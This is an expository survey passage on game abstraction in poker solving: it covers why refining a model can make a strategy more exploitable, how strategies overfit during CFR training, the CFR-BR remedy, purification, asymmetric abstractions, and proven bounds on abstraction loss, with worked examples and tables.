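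A model that resembles the full game more closely may still give a more exploitable strategy. A solver finds two strategies that are best responses to each other within the model, not the strategy in the model that would be least exploitable in the full game. The agent's strategy therefore depends on what the opponent in the model can do. Waugh and colleagues showed that adding detail for either player can make the agent's strategy more exploitable in the full game.

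### Refinement and monotonicity

Two models can differ without either being more detailed. One may separate kings from queens and merge queens with jacks, while the other does the reverse. Waugh and colleagues therefore compare only models where one refines the other. A model refines another if it keeps every distinction and every move that the other has, for both players. Every strategy from the coarser model is then also available in the finer one, because a player can still act the same way in situations that the finer model separates and never use the extra moves.

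Monotonicity is the claim that refining a model never raises exploitability in the full game. Under the strong form, every equilibrium of the finer model is at most as exploitable as every equilibrium of the coarser one. The weak form compares only the least exploitable equilibrium of each model. Both forms can be restricted to refinements of one side of the model. Player monotonicity covers refinements of only the agent's side, and opponent monotonicity covers refinements of only the opponent's side.

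Developers who build ever larger models rely on the strong form, since most solvers are not guaranteed to find a particular equilibrium. Waugh and colleagues found counterexamples to all of these versions.

### A game with two rows and four columns

A simple example is a matrix game. The agent picks a row and the opponent picks a column at the same time, and the entry where they meet is the agent's payoff.

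| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that the agent plays B. Its expected payoff is 7 against column a, 2 + 8p against b, 8 − 3p against c and 6p against d. The smallest of these is the expected payoff the agent is guaranteed in the full game. Near the best p, the smallest is the payoff against c or d. The payoff against c falls as p rises, while the payoff against d increases, so the agent does best where 8 − 3p = 6p. That gives p = 8/9 and a game value of 16/3, or about 5.33.

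If the model contains only columns a and b, the agent can never get more than 7, because the opponent can always play a. The agent gets 7 whenever 2 + 8p is at least 7, so every p from 5/8 to 1 is an equilibrium strategy, including 8/9, the equilibrium strategy in the full game. Adding column c refines the opponent's side of the model, but it moves the agent's best p to 6/11, where 2 + 8p = 8 − 3p. In the full game, the opponent responds to this strategy with d, and the agent gets only 36/11, or about 3.27.

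| Columns in the model | Agent's P(B) | Value of the model | Guaranteed in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 | 0 to 1.58 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 | 2.06 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0 |

The single equilibrium of the three-column model is worse than every equilibrium of the two-column model, so the example is a counterexample to the weak form as well as the strong one. Column c hurts an agent that plays B, which makes A look better. Column d would show that A is dangerous, but the three-column model doesn't include it. The estimate of the game's value improves with each added column, from 7 to 6.36 to 5.33, even though adding column c makes the strategy worse. A developer who judged the model by how well it predicts that value would have approved adding column c.

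Adding moves for the agent can also make its strategy more exploitable. Suppose a model gives the agent only row B and the opponent only column c. The agent has to play B, which guarantees 5 in the full game, 1/3 below the game value. If the developer adds row A, the agent switches to it completely, because A earns 8 against c and B earns 5. An opponent in the full game replies with d, and the agent gets nothing. The agent's exploitability rises from 0.33 to 5.33 because the new move let it take advantage of an opponent that could not play d.

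### The same effect in Leduc hold'em

A matrix with well-chosen numbers could be an unusual case, so Waugh and colleagues next tested Leduc hold'em, the six-card game, using the kinds of simplification that developers were already applying to Texas hold'em. They solved each simplified game by linear programming, took the first player's strategy and calculated its exploitability in the full game.

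The models of the limit version merge cards. The coarsest treats jack, queen and king alike when the player receives the private card, two others set one rank apart, and the finest separates all three. The only thing any of them records about the public card is whether it pairs the private one. The models of the no-limit version remove bets. Each player has 12 chips to bet and can choose from twelve bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in, but the models keep only one to four of those sizes.

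The tables give exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand. In the middle column, both players have the same model. In the last column, only the agent has it and the opponent plays the full game.

| Private cards in the limit game | Both players simplified | Only the agent simplified |
|---|---|---|
| All three merged | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| Queen and king merged | 440.6 | 126.3 |
| Jack and queen merged | 272.2 | 69.0 |
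| All three separate | 359.9 | 55.2 |

| Bets in the no-limit game | Both players simplified | Only the agent simplified |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| Pot, double pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 |

Developers normally simplify the game for both players. When they do, an agent that can tell a jack from a queen before the public card arrives has an exploitability of 359.9, compared with 272.2 for one that cannot. Letting both players bet the size of the pot, as well as go all-in, raises exploitability from 238.0 to 373.3.

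The effect of extra detail also depends on which player in the model receives it. If only the opponent can tell jacks from queens, the agent's exploitability rises only from 272.2 to 274.1. If only the agent can, exploitability rises to 401.3. As with row A in the matrix game, the agent uses its new knowledge against an opponent who lacks it. With bets, by contrast, most of the increase comes when the opponent gets the extra option. Exploitability rises from 238.0 to 246.2 when only the agent gets a pot-size bet, and to 373.3 when the opponent gets it too.

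These figures cover only the first seat, but the result for cards also holds in Waugh's averages over both seats, which are 266.5 for the coarser card model and 320.4 for its refinement.

Refinement helped at other steps. Adding half-pot bets to the model with pot and all-in bets cut exploitability from 373.3 to 185.4, and the most detailed betting model in the table is the least exploitable. The coarsest card model is by far the worst, and its strategy loses more than a player who always folds. So extra detail usually helps even in Leduc, but a developer cannot tell from the model alone whether the next addition will.

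### Choosing among the equilibria of one model

One could still defend larger models against the first row of the matrix example. A model can have many equilibria, and the solver may have happened to find a bad one in the finer game. Waugh and colleagues tested this with a second linear program that finds, among all the equilibria of an abstract game, the one that is least exploitable in the full game.

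The solver's choice can matter a great deal. In one of the limit games, the agent sees everything and the opponent in the model cannot distinguish queens from kings. The first solver found an equilibrium strategy with an exploitability of 345.7, and the best one has 232.9. Both are perfect solutions of the same abstract game, so about a third of the measured weakness came from neither the model nor an unfinished calculation. The program finds only the best equilibrium. Searching for the worst one was too hard even in Leduc, so the full spread may be wider. (These are the corrected figures. Waugh gives 45.3 as the best value for this game.)

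Even choosing the least exploitable equilibrium does not guarantee that a more detailed model gives a less exploitable strategy. When both players separate all three cards, the best equilibrium has an exploitability of 357.7, compared with 272.2 for the one the solver happened to find in the coarser game. Refining only the opponent's view of the cards also increases exploitability. When the agent has full information, its best equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 328.8 if the modeled opponent merges all three cards and 482.7 if the opponent separates them.

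The program is also of little practical use because it needs a complete description of the opponent's strategy in the full game, which takes as much work as solving the game with an unrestricted opponent. A developer who can do that much work would get a much better result by solving the game that way instead. For an agent that separates all three cards, doing so lowers exploitability from 357.7 to 55.2.

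### When refinement cannot hurt

In the last column of both Leduc tables, refining a model never increases exploitability. This must be so, because Waugh and colleagues prove that refining the agent's side never makes the equilibrium strategy more exploitable if the opponent in the model can make every distinction and every move that the full game allows.

The proof is short. Let g(σ₁) be the payoff that a strategy guarantees in the full game:

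g(σ₁) = min over all σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

Let S be the set of strategies that the coarser model allows the agent, and S′ the set that the finer model allows. The opponent in both models can play any σ₂. By the minimax theorem, the agent's equilibrium strategy is therefore the one with the highest g in its set. Since S′ contains everything in S,

max of g over S′ ≥ max of g over S.

The equilibrium strategy of the finer model guarantees at least as much as that of the coarser one. Exploitability is v − g(σ₁), and v is the same in both cases, so the finer model's strategy cannot be more exploitable.

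The argument no longer holds once the model leaves out one of the opponent's options. The solver then maximises the payoff against the opponents that the model allows, which may be much higher than g. A larger set of strategies still raises that maximum, but the strategy that achieves it may have a lower g than before. In the matrix game with all four columns, an agent that has only row B is guaranteed 5, and adding row A raises the guarantee to 5.33. When the model included only column c, adding row A reduced the guarantee to zero.

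The theorem also makes the Leduc tables more informative, because comparing the two columns shows how much of the loss comes from restricting the opponent. An agent whose only bet is all-in is exploitable for 238.0 if its opponent in the model had the same restriction, but for 5.7 if the opponent could bet freely. The agent therefore loses little by lacking the other bets itself, as long as its opponent in the model has them. Limiting the agent's own information about the cards does more harm than limiting its bets, but even an agent that ignores its private card until the public card appears is less exploitable when trained against an unrestricted opponent (219.3) than a fully informed agent trained against a simplified one (between 345.7 and 491.0, depending on the simplification).

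This condition is hard to meet in large poker games. The opponent's half of the solution has to cover the full game, and that half alone is too big to compute by ordinary methods. Waugh and colleagues therefore saw the theorem as an insight into when abstraction is safe rather than as a basis for practice. A later algorithm, CFR-BR, partly overcame this problem in limit hold'em and is covered in the next section.

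Another condition is perfect recall, which many large poker models lack. With imperfect recall, a larger set of strategies still contains one that is at least as good, but an equilibrium may not exist and solvers are no longer guaranteed to find one. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a one-player game, with no opponent to misjudge, in which restoring part of the player's memory can lead to a worse equilibrium, although restoring all of it cannot. The paper uses a weaker concept of equilibrium here, in which the player cannot gain by changing its behaviour at any single information set. It also proves that choosing which memories to restore, when only a limited number can be restored, is computationally hard even with a device that reports the best achievable payoff in any one-player game.

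### Why larger models kept winning matches

If refining a model so easily makes the resulting strategy more exploitable, the competition record needs another explanation. Waugh looked for one by holding a tournament among 25 Leduc strategies, one for each combination of five models for the agent and five for the opponent. Exploitability correlated only weakly with the ranking, at 0.15 when total winnings counted and 0.30 in a format that repeatedly eliminates the weakest player. One of the least exploitable strategies, which ignores its private card in the first round but was trained against an unrestricted opponent, finished 24th in both formats. Among the strategies from models that simplify both players, the one from the largest model did best in the elimination format, consistent with the old assumption.

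Waugh attributes this to dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. For example, a strategy that folds an unbeatable hand on the last round is dominated. Such mistakes lose money to almost anyone, including opponents who are not looking for weaknesses, and most strong programs of the time did not adapt to their opponents. To measure these mistakes, Waugh calculated the most a strategy can lose to an opponent who plays an equilibrium of the full game. Strategies that scored well on this measure tended to place well in the tournament, and larger models tended to produce them. But refining a model does not always improve this measure either, so a refinement can also bring mistakes back.

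Match results are therefore weak evidence that larger models reduce exploitability. They mostly show that larger models remove the mistakes that ordinary opponents punish.

### Abstraction size in limit hold'em

Waugh and colleagues expected the problem to be common in large poker games too, because it was common in Leduc even though they had not designed the Leduc models to produce it. Two years later, Johanson and colleagues' fast best-response calculation made it possible to test this prediction in limit hold'em, where it turned out to be wrong.

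Johanson and colleagues grouped hands in four ways and solved models of increasing size with each, up to several hundred million information sets. In all four cases, larger models gave less exploitable strategies, with diminishing returns. They concluded that the pathologies do not appear common in the types and sizes of abstraction that researchers use for this game.

This is good news for developers, but only two of the comparisons test monotonicity in the strict sense, because most of the larger models do not refine the smaller ones. Cutting a ranked list of hands into six equal groups instead of five moves all the boundaries, so some hands that were in separate groups end up together. For the two strict tests, the researchers took a model with five groups per round and another with six, and split every group in two. Exploitability fell slightly both times. Limit hold'em also fixes the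 size of every bet, so the experiments do not test the effect of adding bet sizes, which made some of the Leduc strategies more exploitable.

Johanson and colleagues also plot the University of Alberta's own programs from 2007 to 2010, which became steadily less exploitable as their models grew. The researchers improved their grouping methods at the same time, so model size was not the only change. The plot also has no entry for 2009, when the university's program was built from separately solved fragments and was far more exploitable than those before and after it. That program's strategy was not an equilibrium of one larger model, so it isn't a counterexample to monotonicity, but it does show that more detail did not by itself protect a program from exploitation.

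One experiment in the same paper suggests that a less accurate model can sometimes produce a less exploitable strategy. For the 2008 match against professionals, the developers of Polaris had solved some abstract games with false payoffs to make the program more aggressive. Adding 7% to the winner's payoff produced a strategy that was exploitable for 227.5 mbb/h in the real game, compared with 235.3 for the equilibrium of the same abstraction with correct payoffs. In a smaller abstraction, a 4% bonus reduced exploitability from 267.2 to 261.2. Johanson and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the false payoffs may hide some of the errors that merging hands introduces. The gains are only 2 to 3%, but they count against the idea that resembling the full game makes a model safe. So does their finding, discussed in the next section, that solving the same abstract game more precisely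 can raise exploitability in the full game.

### Monotonicity in recent papers

In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) restate the theorem for games like hold'em, in which the cards and the betting can vary independently. Their version covers two-player zero-sum games and models that merge cards, and it requires an opponent without any abstraction and perfect recall in the game and in both the coarser and the finer model. They state that a refinement makes the agent strictly less exploitable, which cannot be right, because every model counts as a refinement of itself. Their proof shows only that exploitability does not increase, as in the original theorem.

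Fu and colleagues then tested refinements in a poker game with 40 cards and three betting rounds. Two standard grouping methods produced models with 396 classes of hands in the last round. A model with 3,957 classes refines both of these, one with 51,228 refines that, and the last, with 62,020, merges only hands that are identical apart from the names of the suits. They measured exploitability once with the opponent unabstracted and once with both players abstracted. In both settings, the 3,957-class model was clearly less exploitable than the coarser models and clearly more exploitable than the two finer ones, which were close to each other.

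The second setting is more interesting because refinement helped there even though no theorem covers it. The theorem does not fully cover the first setting either, although the paper describes that setting as having a theoretical guarantee. The model with 3,957 classes discards what the player knew in earlier rounds, so it violates the condition of perfect recall. Fu and colleagues also call the pathology "rare" without giving a count of their own, and the Leduc paper they cite found it to be common.

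Fu, Yin and colleagues are more careful in a later paper, *KrwEmd* (2025). They write that the advantage of a finer model is not strictly guaranteed, and they add tests with an unabstracted opponent specifically to avoid the pathology. Their main comparisons are between models with equal numbers of classes, so they show which grouping is better at a given size, but not the effect of making a model larger. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) takes a similar position. It plots exploitability against model size for many abstractions of a one-card poker game with a 256-card deck, on the expectation that finer ones will typically do better, and it mentions the known exceptions.

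A learned model like that of Kubíček and Lisý avoids the pathology once it has enough capacity to reproduce the full game, as it did in the card game Goofspiel with a limit of 30 information sets for each state of public knowledge. Smaller models can still show the pathology, and an agent for a large game will nearly always have to use one.

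## Overfitting to the simplified game

Exploitability can also rise as training continues on the same model. This differs from the failure of refinement, which appears when the solutions of two models are compared. Johanson and colleagues discovered it in 2011 with their fast best-response calculation. Beyond a certain point, each further round of training made the strategy less exploitable in the abstract game but more exploitable in the full game. They called this a form of overfitting, the machine-learning term for when a program keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

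The earlier example of rock-paper-scissors without scissors can produce the same curve. As training moves the agent from playing paper half the time to always playing it, its exploitability in the model falls steadily to 0. In the full game, its exploitability falls until the agent plays paper two thirds of the time, then climbs to 1. The early training helps in both games because paper beats rock in each, but further training only adapts the agent to an opponent who cannot play scissors.

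### The curves in limit hold'em

In the 2011 experiment, CFR ran for 8 billion iterations on two equally large abstractions of limit hold'em, one with perfect recall and one without. In both, the strategies' exploitability in the full game dropped rapidly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, even though they kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the abstract game.

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, repeated the test with a faster version of CFR on the same abstractions, each of which has 57 million information sets. In the abstraction with ten buckets per round and perfect recall, exploitability reached its lowest observed point, 277 mbb/h, after 45 minutes on 48 processors, and then rose to 305. In the one with 9,000 buckets and imperfect recall, exploitability fell to 241 within the first hour and then rose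 to 289.

Stopping training early can help, but to know when to stop, a developer must measure exploitability in the full game, which nobody can do exactly for no-limit hold'em. Stopping early also recovers only a small part of the loss, as the results of a better remedy show.

### CFR-BR

That remedy, CFR-BR, builds on the theorem that refining the agent's abstraction is safe if the opponent in the model has none. In such a game, the agent's equilibrium strategy is by definition the least exploitable one that its abstraction can express. As training approaches this equilibrium, it therefore reduces exploitability in the full game instead of overfitting to the simplified one. However, the opponent's strategy is hard to compute, because running CFR for an unabstracted opponent in limit hold'em would take 140 terabytes of memory.

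Johanson and colleagues avoided this by replacing the opponent's CFR program with a best responder. The convergence proof for CFR requires only that both players have low average regret, whatever method they use. A player who best-responds in every iteration has no positive regret, because no fixed strategy could have earned more. After T iterations, the agent's average strategy guarantees a payoff within

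ε = Δ · |I₁| · √|A₁| / √T

of the best guarantee available in its abstraction. Here Δ is the range of payoffs, |I₁| is the number of the agent's abstract information sets and |A₁| is the largest number of actions at any of them.

A full best response still takes 76 days of processor time, far too long to repeat in every iteration. CFR-BR therefore divides the game into a trunk, which contains the early betting rounds, and the many subgames that follow. In the version that worked best, the trunk covers the first two rounds, and each iteration has three steps:

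1. The program draws the four public cards that lead to the third round.
2. In the subgames that follow these cards, it computes the opponent's best response to the agent's current strategy, updates the agent with CFR and then discards the best response.
3. In the trunk, it updates both players with CFR and stores the results.

This mixed opponent also has low regret with high probability, so the agent still converges. The method needs 1.07 gigabytes of memory on a 48-processor machine. With a one-round trunk, it needs 57 gigabytes because each subgame is much larger, and it converges more slowly.

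Johanson and colleagues checked the method in a two-round version of hold'em, small enough for ordinary CFR to train against an unabstracted opponent. CFR produced a strategy exploitable for 144 mbb/h when both players used a five-bucket abstraction, and 81 mbb/h when the opponent was unabstracted. CFR-BR also reached 81 mbb/h.

The table gives their results for limit hold'em, in mbb/h. The CFR column shows exploitability at the end of training. The bottom row uses the abstraction of Hyperborean 2011, a University of Alberta competition program.

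| Abstraction | Information sets | CFR | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 buckets per round | 96,056 | not reported | 218.5 |
| 3 buckets per round | 476,934 | not reported | 175.8 |
| 10 buckets per round | 57 million | 305.0 | 92.6 |
| 9,000 buckets, imperfect recall | 57 million | 289.3 | 60.7 |
| Hyperborean 2011, imperfect recall | 5.8 billion | 104.4 | 41.2 |

In the ten-bucket abstraction, CFR-BR removed 212 mbb/h of exploitability, whereas stopping CFR when its exploitability was lowest would have removed only 28. So more than two thirds of the CFR strategy's exploitability came from training against a restricted opponent rather than from grouping the agent's cards coarsely. The two-bucket strategy is small enough to fit on a floppy disk, yet it is less exploitable than five of the seven programs measured from the 2010 competition. The proofs assume perfect recall, so they do not cover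 the last two rows, but the exploitability figures in those rows are still exact.

CFR-BR strategies did worse than CFR strategies in matches. They lost to the final CFR strategy from the same abstraction by 24 to 26 mbb/h with ten buckets and by 17 to 19 with 9,000. Some loss is expected, because an equilibrium of the abstract game cannot lose on average to any strategy available in that game, including the CFR-BR strategy. But CFR-BR strategies also lost more than CFR strategies did against Hyperborean 2011, whose abstraction is a hundred times larger.

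### Purification and thresholding

A remedy that takes much less computation is to change the finished strategy instead of the training. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, argue that the exact probabilities in an abstract equilibrium are often tuned to the abstraction. A low-probability action may appear only because the model is coarse or the solver has not finished. Thresholding removes every action below a chosen probability and scales up the rest. With a threshold of 0.15, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.78, 0.22 and 0. Purification goes further and always plays the most probable action, breaking ties at random.

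This small game, in which the entries are the agent's payoffs, shows how purification can help.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 0 | −31 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In a model without column R, the equilibrium strategy plays U one third of the time to keep the opponent indifferent between L and M. In the full game the opponent plays R, and this strategy gets −11 on average. The purified strategy always plays D and gets −1, which is the value of the game. Ganzfried and colleagues prove that the advantage of purification can be arbitrarily large, but that in other games purification can do arbitrarily large damage.

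On average, purification helped in their experiments. They generated 1.5 million random games with four rows and four columns, solved each without its last row and column, and played the solution against an equilibrium strategy of the full game. Purification improved the outcome in 17% of the games, worsened it in 11% and made no difference in the rest. In Leduc hold'em, it improved 19 of 24 abstract strategies against an equilibrium opponent. The best unpurified strategy lost 43.8 thousandths of a small bet per hand, and the best purified one lost 1.9. In all five cases where purification hurt, at least one player's model merged all three card ranks.

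Ganzfried and colleagues also entered two versions of one program in the 2010 no-limit competition. The purified version won the event for total winnings, and the other, with a threshold of 0.15, came third in the elimination event. The purified version beat the other by 80 mbb/h in direct play.

None of these tests involves a best responder, so they reveal little about the worst case. Ganzfried and colleagues had exact worst-case figures (in mbb/h) for two limit programs, their own GS6 and the University of Alberta's Hyperborean.

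| Threshold | GS6 | Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 463.6 | 235.2 |
| 0.05 | 326.1 | 243.7 |
| 0.15 | 318.5 | 258.5 |
| 0.25 | 335.0 | 277.8 |
| Purified | 349.9 | 437.2 |

Any amount of thresholding made GS6 less exploitable, and a threshold of 0.15 made it least exploitable. Hyperborean became more exploitable with each increase in the threshold. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that too little thresholding leaves a strategy overfitted, while too much makes it randomise so little that its bets reveal its cards. They suspect that thresholding helps more when the abstraction is coarse, which would fit GS6, the more exploitable program, but two programs are not enough to establish this. There is also some doubt about which version of Hyperborean they tested, because the 2011 best-response calculation gave 135 mbb/h, not 235, for the program that entered the 2010 competition.

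### False payoffs

The false payoffs described in the previous section change the training itself and may mask some of the errors from abstraction. Reducing losses helped, as did a bonus for the winner. Johanson and colleagues measured a Polaris strategy trained with losses at showdown reduced by 7%. It was exploitable for 257.2 mbb/h, compared with 266.8 for an equilibrium of the same abstraction. That is a reduction of less than 4%, compared with about 70% for CFR-BR in an abstraction half the size.

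### Different models for the agent and the opponent

Ordinary practice gives both players in the model the same abstraction, while CFR-BR gives the opponent none. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, explored the cases in between. They built abstractions of limit hold'em with 5, 8 and 12 buckets per round, solved all nine pairings with CFR, and added three CFR-BR strategies. Each cell gives exploitability, followed by the average result against the nine CFR strategies, both in mbb/h.

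| Agent's buckets | Opponent has 5 | Opponent has 8 | Opponent has 12 | Opponent unabstracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 317.1 / −16.2 | 283.4 / −16.8 | 234.4 / −19.7 | 122.4 / −37.6 |
| 8 | 379.7 / +0.7 | 312.8 / +0.3 | 255.8 / −2.0 | 101.3 / −23.1 |
| 12 | 435.8 / +19.0 | 378.9 / +18.9 | 289.2 / +15.8 | 87.3 / −11.5 |

Giving the opponent more detail makes the agent less exploitable in every row of the table, but also lowers its winnings. Giving the agent more detail raises both its winnings and its exploitability in each of the first three columns. The most successful strategy in matches, with 12 buckets for the agent and 5 for its opponent, is also the most exploitable. The least exploitable strategy loses head-to-head even to the one with five buckets for each player.

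Giving both players equally detailed models, the usual choice, is therefore a compromise that is best for neither purpose. A developer who wants a safer agent can even use less memory for the agent's side. An agent with 5 buckets that trained against an opponent with 12 is exploitable for 234 mbb/h, compared with 289 when both have 12. Bard and colleagues describe such cases as the first abstraction pathologies outside toy games. These cases qualify the reassuring limit hold'em results in the previous section, which all came from models that were equally detailed for both players. They are not strict counterexamples to monotonicity, because the bucket boundaries differ and none of the three abstractions refines another.

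The trade-off between safety and winnings is clearest for the agent with 12 buckets. Replacing its 12-bucket opponent with an unabstracted one cuts exploitability by 202 mbb/h but turns an average win of 16 mbb/h into a loss of 12. The agent is certain to lose that 27 mbb/h against this field, and the protection helps only if an opponent finds a large part of the weakness. Bard and colleagues would accept the loss where the worst outcome is injury or death, but would choose a detailed agent and a coarser opponent where other players are unlikely to find the worst case. Ganzfried and colleagues make a similar point about the 2010 competition, where 15 of the 17 programs with published descriptions played a fixed strategy and did not try to exploit anyone.

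The conflict is less severe if the developer knows a particular opponent's strategy. Bard and colleagues trained agents against an opponent that followed the known strategy with probability p and otherwise chose freely. Increasing p makes the agent win more against the known strategy but generally makes it more exploitable by others. When the free part of the training opponent had 12 buckets instead of 8, agents could win as much while being less exploitable, across the whole range of trade-offs. Some of these agents were less exploitable than the abstract equilibrium from the same models. Bard and colleagues could not explain this but noted that it resembled the false-payoff results. The result may also depend on the opponent they used, which had trained with a 25% bonus for winning.

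### Deep reinforcement learning

Recent work with neural networks has found a related problem in agents that train from altered starting positions. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) begin training games midway, from positions in recorded play. They aim to help agents in long games such as StarCraft, where a beginner may never reach the important decisions by chance. The rules stay the same, but the new starts can change what a player should believe about hidden information.

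Lanier and colleagues showed this with a small game in which player 1 makes a hidden choice and player 2 responds. If every training game starts just after that choice, with each option equally common, player 2 learns to treat the options as equally likely. In the real game, player 1 can then choose whichever option player 2 responds to worst. Agents trained only from such positions settled at an exploitability above 0.7, compared with almost zero for agents trained from the normal start. The cause resembles the one in poker, in that the training opponent lacks a choice that the real opponent has.

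Their remedy is to start half the games normally and tell the network which kind of start each game has, so that it can learn a separate strategy for the real game while keeping the skills it learned from the easier starts. This largely removed the bias. The problem hardly appeared in the two standard games they tested, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and Goofspiel, so it is unclear how often it would matter in practice.

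The agents settled at a poor strategy, but Lanier and colleagues do not report that they had passed a better one on the way, so this is not overfitting in the strict sense. Kubíček and Lisý's algorithm would be a more direct test, since it trains a model and then solves games within it. Even when the model had enough capacity to represent a small version of Goofspiel exactly, the strategies were still somewhat exploitable, mainly because the network predicted payoffs inaccurately. But they measured exploitability only over the last fifth of training, so they would have missed an earlier low point like the one in poker.

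## What can be proved about the loss from simplifying

A short proof bounds the loss when a model's only fault is wrong payoffs, which were the main problem in Kubíček and Lisý's Goofspiel experiment. Bounds for models that delete moves or merge situations require stronger assumptions, which the best poker models do not meet.

### Errors in the payoffs

Take a two-player zero-sum matrix game and a model of it with the same rows and columns. If every payoff in the model is within d of the true one, the agent's equilibrium strategy from the model is exploitable for at most 2d in the full game. Let v be the true game value, w the value of the model and σ₁ the agent's strategy. The proof has two steps:

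1. In the model, σ₁ earns at least w against every opponent. Restoring the true payoffs costs at most d, so σ₁ earns at least w − d in the full game.
2. An equilibrium strategy of the full game earns at least v there, and so at least v − d in the model. No strategy can guarantee more than w in the model, so w is at least v − d.

Together, these steps show that σ₁ guarantees at least v − 2d.

The loss can be as large as the limit of 2d. If the opponent has only one move and the agent's two rows are worth −1 and 1, a model that gives both rows a payoff of 0 has d = 1. The agent may then always play the worse row and get 2 less than it would from the better row. If the solver stops early and the strategy guarantees only w − e in the model, the same steps give a limit of 2d + e.

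The proof uses only the expected payoff of each pair of strategies, so it also covers game trees with hidden information, as long as the model keeps all the moves and information sets. Wrong chance probabilities also count as payoff errors. If payoffs lie between 0 and 10 and a model shifts one percentage point of probability from one deal to another, the expected payoff changes by at most 0.1.

### Deleted moves and merged situations

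If a model of rock-paper-scissors leaves out scissors but gets every other payoff exactly right, an agent that always plays paper is optimal in the model but has an exploitability of 1 in the full game. The first step of the proof fails because the agent's guarantee in the model covers only opponents who play rock or paper.

The proof also works if every deleted move has a substitute in the model whose payoff is within d of its own, whatever the other player does. An opponent who uses a deleted move then does at most d more damage than with its substitute, and the agent's own deleted moves would have earned at most d more than their substitutes. The limit is again 2d. Scissors has no close substitute, because rock and paper each differ from it by 2 points against some move. So d is 2 and the limit is 4, even though no strategy in this game is exploitable for more than 1 point.

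Close substitutes are easier to find when an action is a number, such as a price. If the payoff changes by at most k for each unit of price, and the model keeps prices spaced s apart, then d is at most ks/2. Developers usually choose these grids by rules of thumb, without a bound on solution quality. Kroer and Sandholm's *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games* (2015) extends their bounds for game trees to continuous actions.

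Merging situations leaves every payoff in the tree unchanged but removes strategies. If two situations require opposite actions, an agent that cannot tell them apart must play badly in at least one. Merging the opponent's situations can also make the agent more exploitable, as it did in Leduc. A useful bound therefore has to compare each situation with the situations merged with it.

### Symmetries that cost nothing

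Merging situations that differ only in their labels loses nothing. Kroer and Sandholm (2014), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, credit Gilpin and Sandholm's 2007 work with introducing such lossless abstraction, for a class called games of ordered signals. An equilibrium of a game simplified this way is also an equilibrium of the full game.

The suits in hold'em show why. Swapping hearts and spades changes neither the payoffs nor the probability of any deal. Suppose an agent treats all suits alike and an opponent has an exploit that depends on suits. The opponent could instead rename the suits at random before each hand and then use the exploit. The average winnings would be the same, because the agent plays the same way under every renaming. But this randomised exploit also treats all suits alike, so it was already available in the smaller game, and the opponent can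 win no more on average in the full game.

Four suits can be renamed in 24 ways, so treating them as interchangeable saves at most a factor of 24. In limit hold'em, Johanson's counts give a factor of about 23. *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, 2018) reports that lossless abstraction made it possible to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game with 3.1 billion nodes. In larger games it did not save enough, so researchers turned to lossy abstractions.

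Die-roll poker, a small test game, allows a different kind of lossless merger. Each player antes one chip, rolls a private die and bets, then rolls a second die and bets again. The higher total wins. After the second roll, a player may have seen any of 36 sequences of two numbers, but only eleven totals are possible. An agent can forget the separate numbers at that point and lose nothing. The bound on the loss that Kroer and Sandholm calculated also reaches zero when the sequences are grouped into eleven buckets.

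### Adding up errors over a game tree

Most situations in a large game are only similar. To bound the loss from merging them, Kroer and Sandholm match each history and end point under one information set with a counterpart under the other. They then measure three errors:

- The payoff error, R, is the difference between the payoffs of matched end points, averaged where chance moves and taken at its largest where players move.
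- The chance error, T, adds up the differences in the probability that chance leads to matched end points, and multiplies the sum by the largest payoff.
- The information error, D, does the same for the probabilities of the histories within each information set. It measures how much a player's beliefs about hidden facts should differ between the two situations.

An exact equilibrium of the abstract game is then an ε-equilibrium of the full game, with

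ε = max over the player's plans of the sum over information sets I of π(I) · [2 · (R + T) + D].

Here π(I) is the probability that chance and the other players allow I to be reached, and the sum covers the information sets that the plan can lead to. With several players, ε is the largest of their individual values. In a two-player zero-sum game, each strategy in an ε-equilibrium is exploitable for at most 2ε. The theorem also covers other games, where an ε-equilibrium does not guarantee such a bound.

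In a small example with no opponent, an agent sees signal X or signal Y, each half the time, and can take a sure 5 points or a gamble that pays 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.55 after X and 0.45 after Y. The best strategy gambles only after X and earns 5.25 on average. If a model merges the signals, the agent averages 5 whichever choice it makes, so the true loss is 0.25.

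To calculate the bound, we match success with success and failure with failure. Each probability differs by 0.1, so T is (0.1 + 0.1) · 10 = 2, while R and D are zero. Each signal contributes 2 · 2 = 4, weighted by one half, so ε is 4, which is sixteen times the true loss. The bound also depends on how the designer writes the game down. If the designer replaces each gamble with a single end point that has the average payoff, 5.5 or 4.5, the chance error disappears, the payoff error is 1 and ε falls to 2.

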